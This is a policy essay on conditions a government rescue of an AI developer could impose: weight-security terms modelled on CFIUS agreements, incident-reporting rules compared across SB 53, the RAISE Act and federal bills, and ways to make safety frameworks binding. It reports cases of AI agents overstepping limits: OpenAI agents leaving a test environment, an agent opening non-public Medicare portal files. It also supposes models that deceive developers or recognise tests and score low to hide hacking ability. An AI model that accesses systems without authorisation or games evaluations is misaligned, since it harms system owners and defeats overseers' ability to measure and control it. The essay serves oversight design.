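The US government already writes and enforces security contracts with private companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investment for national security risks. It can clear a deal that creates such a risk if the parties sign a mitigation agreement, a contract in which they accept security duties. CFIUS guidance from July 2026 covers eight common kinds of risk, including cybersecurity and technology transfer, according to Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026). The guidance includes sample terms, which CFIUS calls illustrative.

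CFIUS explains that it may use such an agreement only if it expects the measures to work and has a suitable way to verify compliance. Officials drafting a rescue could apply the same test to every condition, which would rule out many of the vaguer ones.

A company under a mitigation agreement often has to appoint a security officer, sometimes one the government has approved. The officer works for the company but must be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present. CFIUS also expects officers to act in the interest of national security and to report any conflict with their other roles at the company.

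All of this depends on someone holding the post. At one company, the majority shareholders had every independent director removed. This left the board without a security director, a similar role, and its government security committee defunct. The company paid an $8.5 million penalty in 2024, according to CFIUS. A rescue agreement could set a deadline for replacing the officer and forbid the firm from giving anyone new access to the weights while the post is vacant.

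The next part limits who can access which systems. Typical terms restrict access to authorized people, separate sensitive networks from the rest, and require notice before data moves to a new location. The number of people who need access to model weights is the hardest number to agree on. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting it to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets engineers use the weights without being able to copy them would reduce the conflict.

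Hardware can also slow down anyone who gets in. If the weights fill two terabytes and the only connection out of storage carries one gigabyte an hour, copying them takes 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, which would give the firm plenty of time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, and some believed the limits would severely harm legitimate use.

CFIUS notes that mitigation agreements frequently require companies to keep records and report incidents. RAND puts basic access logs at SL1 and hardware protection for the logs at SL4, because an intruder with enough access can otherwise erase the evidence. The example firm could send a daily copy of its logs to storage that its own administrators can't alter. Officials could then still investigate a theft in month 20, after the loan was gone.

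An outside auditor or monitor reads those records and tests whether the controls work. The committee uses such firms partly for their technical knowledge and their ability to staff a job quickly. Its agreements can require the firms to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, which matters in AI because a security company may also hope to sell its products to the developer.

Government inspectors also make their own visits. They interview executives and ordinary staff, look at records, and check the doors and computer accounts.

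If a breach is found, the committee can impose a penalty, negotiate a repair plan, ask a court for an order or reopen its review of the deal, but it often does less. For a minor first offense, its agencies may send only a letter recording the violation, which can count against the company later.

### What the committee's record shows

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, or about one for every six agreements. Even if no company was visited twice, a company could expect a visit only about once every six years, which is longer than the five-year term of the example firm's loan.

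CFIUS's annual report acknowledges breaches but does not count them, so an outsider cannot calculate how often companies break their agreements. It notes that many breaches lead to no penalty, and it discloses no fines for breaches in 2025. The law firm Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* contrasts this with five penalties in 2024 but warns that there may be undisclosed penalties. Colin Costello, a lawyer who used to represent the intelligence agencies at the committee, told MLex (2026) that companies report most violations themselves. This may be because companies are honest or because inspectors rarely find violations on their own.

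Inspection also depends on who is in office. There were 79 visits in 2024, when the Biden administration was emphasizing compliance. MLex calculates an average of 39 for the other four years it compares, so the 2025 figure looks more like a return to normal than a collapse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) had already found that the number of agreements had nearly quadrupled in a decade while the committee still lacked documented processes for enforcing them. Officials at several agencies told GAO that staffing affected their monitoring.

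A rescue agreement for one large AI developer could easily improve on CFIUS oversight by specifying the number of visits. Four visits a year, two of them unannounced, would be far more than most companies get under CFIUS, and the developer could pay for them.

### T-Mobile and TikTok

T-Mobile signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 for its merger with Sprint because the combined firm would have foreign owners. The committee found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data and failed to report some incidents promptly. It issued a first notice of penalty in 2023 and settled the case in 2024 for $60 million.

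The $60 million fine against T-Mobile was the largest in the committee's history and the first for which it named the company, according to Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). T-Mobile replied that technical problems had affected a few requests for information from law enforcement, that it had reported the issue and that no data had been breached, but the committee concluded that the violations had harmed national security. Because the details are secret, outsiders can't judge who was right.

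The penalty came about three years after the last violation. If the example firm left its weights exposed in month 20 and the case took as long, the government would collect the fine in about month 56, after the firm had repaid its loan and changed owners. A fine of $60 million would be 0.3 percent of the firm's yearly revenue.

The central issue in the dispute over the video app TikTok was what outsiders could verify. TikTok wanted to keep its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, as its owner, so it offered the US government an agreement under which a separate American subsidiary would control US users' data and the software company Oracle would store the data and inspect the app's code. Outsiders could have checked some of this fairly well, such as where the servers were and who logged in to them.

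The government argued in court that it could not check the rest. It said the code was too large and changed too often for a complete review, and officials doubted that they would notice if ByteDance misused the data it would still receive. The government never accepted ByteDance's offer. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

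Model weights are easier to monitor than TikTok's code. An auditor needs to know only where the files are, who can open them and how much data has left the facility, not what the numbers do. Monitoring becomes harder if the agreement also covers the software around the weights, because the firm's engineers constantly rewrite it.

### Open-ended duties and fixed tasks

Current US policy disfavors long security agreements. The White House (2025) promised in its America First Investment Policy to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. It said that agreements in general should give companies definite tasks with a deadline, instead of costly duties that never end.

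The committee has since moved in that direction, though it may have started before the policy. The share of transactions it cleared with mitigation fell from about 15 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024, before the policy existed. The law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) points out that the figures don't show that the policy caused the decline. The committee ended 25 mitigation agreements in 2024 and 23 in 2025. Costello says officials are looking for "zombie" agreements, old ones whose risk has faded or which newer rules have made unnecessary.

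Part of a weight-security condition could reasonably follow the policy. The example firm could delete its spare copies within 30 days, move the rest to protected storage within 90 and install the connection limit within 180. An inspector could confirm each task and mark it complete.

But protecting weights, unlike installing a device, is ongoing work, and someone still has to read the logs in year four. These duties need an end date that depends on the risk. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding particular copies has no value. By the same reasoning, the agreement could release the firm from guarding a model once equally capable weights are freely available from any developer, with a named agency deciding when that has happened. Given how fast AI models improve, that might end the duty for most of the firm's older models well before year five.

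### What a rescue contract can copy

CFIUS has power over a company because a statute lets it set terms for a deal that a foreign investor wants to complete or keep. A domestic rescue involves no foreign investor who needs approval, and the government loses its power as a lender once the firm repays.

A contract alone can impose most of the same practical requirements. The firm can agree to appoint a security officer, limit access, keep logs, pay an auditor and admit inspectors. It can also promise to report break-ins and to pay a stated sum for each breach, even after repayment.

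A rescue agency would not have the committee's statutory powers. It couldn't impose a civil penalty under the foreign investment law, reopen a review, since none would have taken place, or rely on a presidential order to sell the company. Courts have little experience enforcing such orders in any case. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued two Chinese companies that had not sold their interests in an American business, Jupiter Systems, as a presidential order required. The department described the suit as the first of its kind in a federal district court, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

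Congress could put similar penalties in the law that funds the rescue. Without them, the government would have to sue for breach of contract like any other party. The sale in year four could involve CFIUS again only if the buyer were foreign.

### Copies in another company's data center

Suppose the example firm keeps its frontier model's weights in a cloud company's data center. It has also used that model to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The rescue agreement requires SL3 protection for "the model's weights".

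A cloud company that hosts the firm's weights isn't bound by the rescue agreement unless it signs. Its technicians might be able to reach the machines that hold the weights, and it might not let government inspectors in. The agreement can address this only by forbidding the firm to store weights with any host that hasn't accepted the same access limits, logs and inspections in writing. A large cloud company may see no reason to accept those terms from a struggling customer. Officials should ask the host to accept them before paying out the loan, because the host is probably one of the creditors the loan would pay and so has a reason to agree.

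Confidential computing could reduce how much the firm has to trust its host. It protects data even while a chip is processing it, so the machine's owner can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored the technology, but the mid-2024 report described it as not yet ready for full production use. An agreement could require it once an auditor confirmed that it worked on the firm's equipment.

The agreement should also define "copy" broadly enough to include backups, checkpoints, compressed versions and versions with extra training, because any of these can give a thief most of what he wants. RAND lists less secure spare copies as a separate attack route. The firm could keep a register of every copy and its location, and send it to the government with the quarterly list of models.

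A CFIUS case shows why the register needs checking. Several parties had agreed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when an acquisition closed, but they failed to make sure the transfer happened, so the protections didn't cover everything they were supposed to. The parties agreed to an $18 million penalty, parts of which the committee could waive, and the foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary.

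A smaller model distilled from a large one, meaning trained on its outputs, is harder to classify than a copy. It has its own weights, so a clause covering only copies would miss it, even if it were nearly as dangerous as the large model. Extending the clause to everything derived from the large model would go too far, because it could then cover a customer-service chatbot that is no use to an attacker.

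The agreement could instead use ability to decide which models need SL3, applying the public tests that define a frontier model for outside testing. Suppose the threshold on a hacking test is 60 points. The large model scores 80 and the smaller one 65, so both need SL3. A still smaller version that scores 40 needs only ordinary protection. The firm couldn't sell the 65-point model for customers to run on their own computers, because no customer's laptop meets SL3. It would have to offer the model through its own service or first reduce the model's hacking ability, and it might lose sales either way.

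Outsiders can use distillation too. A rival can imitate the large model without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. SL3 limits how many queries one account may make, but a rival can open many accounts. The firm would have to look for patterns across accounts, and its largest customers may show similar patterns.

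## Reporting of safety incidents

When testing misses a danger or a thief gets past security, the firm is often the first to know. A reporting condition requires it to tell the government within a set time. The two hardest terms to draft are the definition of an incident and the start of the reporting period. If either is vague, a firm can comply with the condition without reporting anything.

### What counts as an incident

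Suppose the example firm sells an AI agent that does office work for hospitals. If the agent gets into another hospital's patient records without permission, the firm has a safety incident, because its model acted outside its instructions and affected an outsider. If the agent tries to get in and fails only because the other hospital's server is down, the firm has had a near miss. In a security breach, people attack the firm, for instance by copying its model weights. If the agent attacks a simulated hospital in a closed test, the firm has a bad test result, which belongs in the testers' report.

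An event can move from one category to another. For example, the Hugging Face break-in began as a test and became an incident when OpenAI's agents left the test environment.

Some definitions of an AI incident require actual harm, which excludes near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, defines an incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, property loss or infringement of rights. It also reports that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

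The definition of a safety incident matters most when the damage comes late. Suppose a thief copies the example firm's weights in month 20 and nobody has been hurt yet. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The firm would not have to report the theft to California at the point when a warning would be most useful. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, has no injury requirement, so the firm would have to report the theft within 72 hours.

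New York's original bill defined safety incidents to include events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final RAISE Act is narrower, counting theft of model weights and loss of control only if they result in death or injury, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

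### The existing clauses and the federal bills

SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, has been in force since January 2026. The final RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The table also includes two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

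| Rule | Events that trigger a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
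| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours after the firm determines, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, all from awareness of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
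| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | As SB 53, but with no injury test for weight theft or loss of control | 72 hours after the firm has facts supporting a reasonable belief | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access; weight theft; dangerous capabilities; near misses | 7 days after the firm knows or reasonably believes it | The Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per day |

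Both state laws and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that report goes to the police or a similar authority. All three define a "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

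Hochul first proposed a 15-day reporting deadline for New York, the same as California's, instead of 72 hours, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The negotiators kept the 72-hour deadline.

The AI Incident Reporting Act has the widest list of reportable incidents. A firm would have to report a model that could materially help someone build a biological weapon, even if nobody had used it that way, so a bad test result could be reportable. The bill defines a near miss as a case where serious harm was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as luck or an incompetent user, prevented it. A firm would not have to report a case where its safeguards prevented the harm.

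Neither bill is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July and that its Republican sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and may advance it without him. The original would bar states from setting their own incident-reporting rules for frontier AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), while her new version would override only weaker state laws. A rescue agreement should therefore set its own definition of an incident and its own reporting deadline, because Congress could unintentionally change a condition that only required the firm to follow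 "applicable reporting law".

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the incident and 10 to 40 days after learning of it. In October, OpenAI called its response "not good enough".

SB 53 was in force, but it probably did not require a report. Opening files does not injure anyone, and the deception clause would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The RAISE Act would have had the same gap.

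The FRONTIER Act might have covered the case as a "loss of control", a term it doesn't define. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong essay by a self-described non-lawyer, interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. OpenAI could argue that its agent was badly supervised rather than out of control. The AI Incident Reporting Act fits better because it lists attempts by a model to gain unauthorized access to systems. Under the EU code, the event might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, though a European reporting duty probably doesn't apply to an incident at an Australian portal.

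Suppose all five had applied. The exact day in August matters, so the table takes the first and the last.

| Deadline | Due if OpenAI learned on August 1 | Due if OpenAI learned on August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act) | August 4 | September 3 |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | August 6 | September 5 |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | August 8 | September 7 |
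| 15 days (SB 53) | August 16 | September 15 |

A report made on September 10 misses the three shorter deadlines no matter which day OpenAI learned of the incident. It meets California's deadline if OpenAI learned of it on August 26 or later.

Even a report filed on time would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York, Brussels or Washington. None of these clauses requires the firm to notify the owner of the system its model entered, in this case the Australian government.

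### When the clock starts

In her signing memo of December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul described the 72-hour reporting deadline as running from the firm's own determination that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A firm could then delay the deadline by leaving its investigation open. Under the final law, the 72 hours also start when the firm learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. This second trigger covers a firm that avoids drawing a conclusion, but not one that never looks at its logs.

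A reporting deadline that runs from when the firm should have known would cover both. If OpenAI's logs recorded the Medicare access on June 18 and a careful company reviews such logs once a week, OpenAI should have known by June 25, and a 72-hour report would have been due on June 28. The September 10 report would then have been 74 days late, instead of 7 to 37 days late under a deadline that runs from actual knowledge.

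Lawyers can argue for years about whether a firm "should have known" of an incident, and nearly everything looks obvious afterwards. A rescue agreement could avoid most of that argument by fixing how long the firm has to notice a warning sign. The example firm would agree to search its agents' logs every seven days for listed warning signs, such as logins to systems the customer doesn't own. The reporting period would start when the firm had grounds to believe an incident had occurred, or seven days after a listed sign appeared in the logs, whichever came first.

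### What a rescue agreement could add

The agreement could require the firm to file a report within 72 hours whenever someone copies the weights without permission or a model enters an outsider's system without authorization, whether or not anyone was hurt. The firm would also have to notify the owner of the affected system within that time. Near misses could go into a monthly list, because a small agency would soon stop reading urgent reports if every failed login produced one.

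Officials also need better evidence than the state laws provide. A report to California must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The rescue agreement could require the firm to hand over the agent's full logs within ten days of the report. The firm would have to keep those logs until the end of year five, because incidents come to light slowly. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of June 18 before August.

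The largest gap is in publication. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized totals each year. The FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern, although *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes one supporter, Representative Erin Houchin, as saying that a model's escape from testing "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A rescued firm could publish an account of each serious incident within 90 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

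The drafters also need to avoid weakening existing law. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity, and a federal rescue agreement would be such a contract. If the agreement's confidentiality clause forbade the firm to discuss incidents with anyone but the lender, the firm could argue that it no longer had to report to California. A sentence in the agreement stating that all state reporting duties continue would prevent this.

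### Penalties and protected reports

A penalty for having an incident gives the firm a reason to hide it. Suppose the penalty is $50 million for a break-in the firm reports and $100 million for one it hides, but the government has only a one in five chance of discovering a hidden break-in. Hiding it then costs the firm $20 million on average, less than reporting it. The agreement can reverse this incentive by waiving the penalty for incidents the firm reports on time and keeping it for those the firm reports late or not at all.

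American aviation has used a version of this bargain for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA an account of it, and NASA removes the identifying details before sharing it. The FAA can still find a violation over the same event, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents,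 crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots found to have committed a violation in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so the protection seems to get people to report problems. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't be used to determine how often a problem occurs.

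The comparison with pilots fits engineers better than companies. An engineer who left a test environment open is in much the same position as a pilot, and the agreement could forbid the firm to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake. A company has lawyers and investors, and it couldn't report anonymously as pilots do through NASA, because everyone would know which company a report under a rescue agreement came from. Airlines must report accidents to federal investigators regardless of what protection their pilots have.

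The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and would bar governments from using the information to regulate that developer. Governments could still respond to a danger, enforce the reporting duty and prove liability from independent evidence. A rescue agreement could adopt the Act's ban on using a report to set penalties, but it shouldn't adopt the other protections, because officials who learn of a break-in must be able to demand repairs.

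### Silence after repayment

Suppose that in month 30, after the example firm has repaid its loan, its agent enters a bank's systems and the firm's managers decide to say nothing about it.

Employees may report an incident themselves, and SB 53 protects some who report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If a worker shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and only reports of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An engineer without that responsibility who noticed the bank's files would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute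 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The rescue agreement could broaden the protection for employees who report an untested model so that it covers all staff and contractors who report a breach of any condition.

Retained logs help if someone outside the firm can search them. If one agent session in a thousand contains a violation, an auditor who reads 2,000 randomly chosen sessions has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one. If there is a single break-in among ten million sessions, the chance of finding it is 0.02 percent. Because random checks will probably miss rare events, the auditor should also search for the listed warning signs.

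The bank might notice the intrusion itself. Members of the public can already report incidents to California's emergency office, but the office must review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review the others. A better rule would require the government to answer a victim's report within, say, 14 days and let it compare the time and network address of the intrusion with the AI firm's logs. The cloud company that hosts the agents could confirm the match from its own connection records, which would help if the AI firm had altered its logs. The cloud company would need to have agreed to keep those records for long enough.

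The firm could also add incidents to its signed quarterly list of models, and state when there were none. Managers would then have to lie in writing to hide an incident, instead of just failing to file a report.

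## Turning a published safety framework into an obligation

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which explain what dangers they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. A rescue agreement that says only "the firm shall follow its safety framework" would be weak, because the firm wrote the framework knowing that it could change it, and much of the wording probably commits it to very little. Officials writing an agreement over a weekend would still be tempted to use that clause, since the firm could hardly object to its own policy.

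### What a framework contains

A framework usually starts with a list of dangers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that most developers track two to four. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of people and loss of control over the model.

The developer sets a threshold for each danger, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer also describes how it will test its models and how it will respond when one reaches a threshold. It might add filters that block dangerous questions, protect the model weights better or pause development.

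Suppose the example firm's framework covers cyberattacks and uses the same hacking test and 60-point threshold as its security condition. Under this framework, if a model scores 60 or more, the firm will not release it until its security meets SL3 and its filters have withstood an attack by outside experts. Anyone can work out in advance what the firm should do with a model that scores 80, but few real frameworks are this clear.

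### How the frameworks score

Stelling and her colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A company got 0 percent on a criterion it never mentioned and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

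The last column of the table shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
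| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Google DeepMind scored 20 percent overall, xAI scored 16 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Almost none committed to looking for unidentified dangers, and seven of the 12 had nothing on internal audits.

These scores measure documents, so a careful company with a thin framework scores badly. They also can't show whether a threshold is in the right place, because a company can score well for a clear threshold that is far too high. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't mean it does a third of what it should. But a rescue agreement would refer to the document itself, so its wording is the right thing to measure for that purpose.

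### Anthropic's revision of 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The wording was loose, with Anthropic writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 on February 24, 2026.

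Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Second, the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible.

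Anthropic wrote in the policy that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also considered keeping the pledge but defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could always comply. It deserves some credit for rejecting this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

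The company still promises to delay a very capable model in limited circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over competitors. It also added regular reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports, and public safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some decided that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it was free to revise it, but a lender cannot rely on a promise the borrower can withdraw.

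Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be right, but the example firm could make it on any day of its five-year agreement. A company that has just escaped bankruptcy will nearly always have a rival ahead of it, so a promise to delay only while it leads would almost never apply.

Other developers have given less explanation. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. Six companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so.

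### What the law already makes binding

California's SB 53 gives safety frameworks some legal force. A developer of frontier models with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the framework, the developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.

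SB 53 does not set the level of any threshold or forbid a developer to weaken its framework. After a "material modification", the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 leaves "material modification" undefined. The law also sets no standard for the justification.

A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces the same $1 million maximum penalty as one that fails to report an incident. The example firm earns that much in under half an hour. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

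A company may also have more than one framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to address laws such as SB 53. Stelling and colleagues considered Anthropic's scaling policy at the time more comprehensive. California's duty to comply may therefore apply only to the less comprehensive document. If a rescue agreement referred simply to "the safety framework", the two sides could disagree about which document they had meant.

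SB 53 also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Consumer-protection law can have a similar effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its own practices, for instance by claiming to follow a safety policy that it ignores. A company that openly weakens its policy and then follows the weaker version has deceived nobody, so neither law would stop it. (OpenAI has also made safety promises directly to state attorneys general, which are probably harder to withdraw.)

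The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has no legal force. Leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four steps:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack into other systems or access them in unintended ways.
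2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording under which the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as it intended.

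On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A rescue agreement could make the four steps and these deadlines binding, but its drafters would still have to decide what the controls must achieve.

### Three ways to refer to a framework

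The rescue agreement could bind the firm to its framework as it stood on signing day, as the firm later amends it, or as amended with the government's consent. Suppose the example firm has an unreleased frontier model that scores 80 points on hacking, and a week after receiving its money it raises its hacking threshold from 60 points to 85.

If the lawyers attached a copy of the signing-day text to the agreement, the firm must still treat the model as dangerous despite the change. If it releases the model without the promised safeguards, it breaches the rescue agreement, even though it is following its current published policy and therefore complying with SB 53.

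If the agreement refers to the framework "as amended from time to time", the firm can publish the new threshold, explain that the old one was too cautious and release the model without breaching the agreement. The government would then have lent $30 billion in return for a commitment that the firm could drop within a week. The company that buys the firm in year four could also replace the framework with its own.

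A firm that loosens its own safety framework need not be acting in bad faith. The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online shows that in May 2025 it narrowed the list of attackers that one of its security standards, ASL-3, had to stop. The standard had previously excluded sophisticated insiders only if they worked for a state, and the revision excluded all of them. Anthropic called the revision minor and activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

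If changes need officials' consent, the 60-point threshold applies until they have reviewed the firm's reasons for changing it. They might agree to raise it to 85 if the firm can show that models scoring below that can't do serious damage.

The signing-day text works much worse when the science changes. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A future model might recognize the firm's hacking test and score 40, then hack far better once customers had it. The firm would still have complied fully, even though the test no longer measured the model's real hacking ability.

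A contract that fixes a framework's original text can also penalize improvements. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic replaced its specified tests for autonomous behavior with ones it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also finished one round of tests three days late. Both might have been breaches under such a contract. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had amended its policy seven times in 32 months. At that rate, a framework would change about 13 times during a five-year agreement.

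A firm that can amend its framework freely could replace the useless test within days, but one that needs consent would have to wait, perhaps for months if the request went to the government's small testing center.

The best rule would probably let the firm tighten its framework at once but require officials' written consent to loosen it. Officials would have 30 days to answer and publish their reasons, and the old text would stay in force if they didn't reply. The firm could start using a new test immediately but would have to keep running the outdated one until officials agreed to drop it. A model that reached the threshold on either test would count as dangerous. Running both tests takes more computing time, but the firm never has to wait for permission to use a better test.

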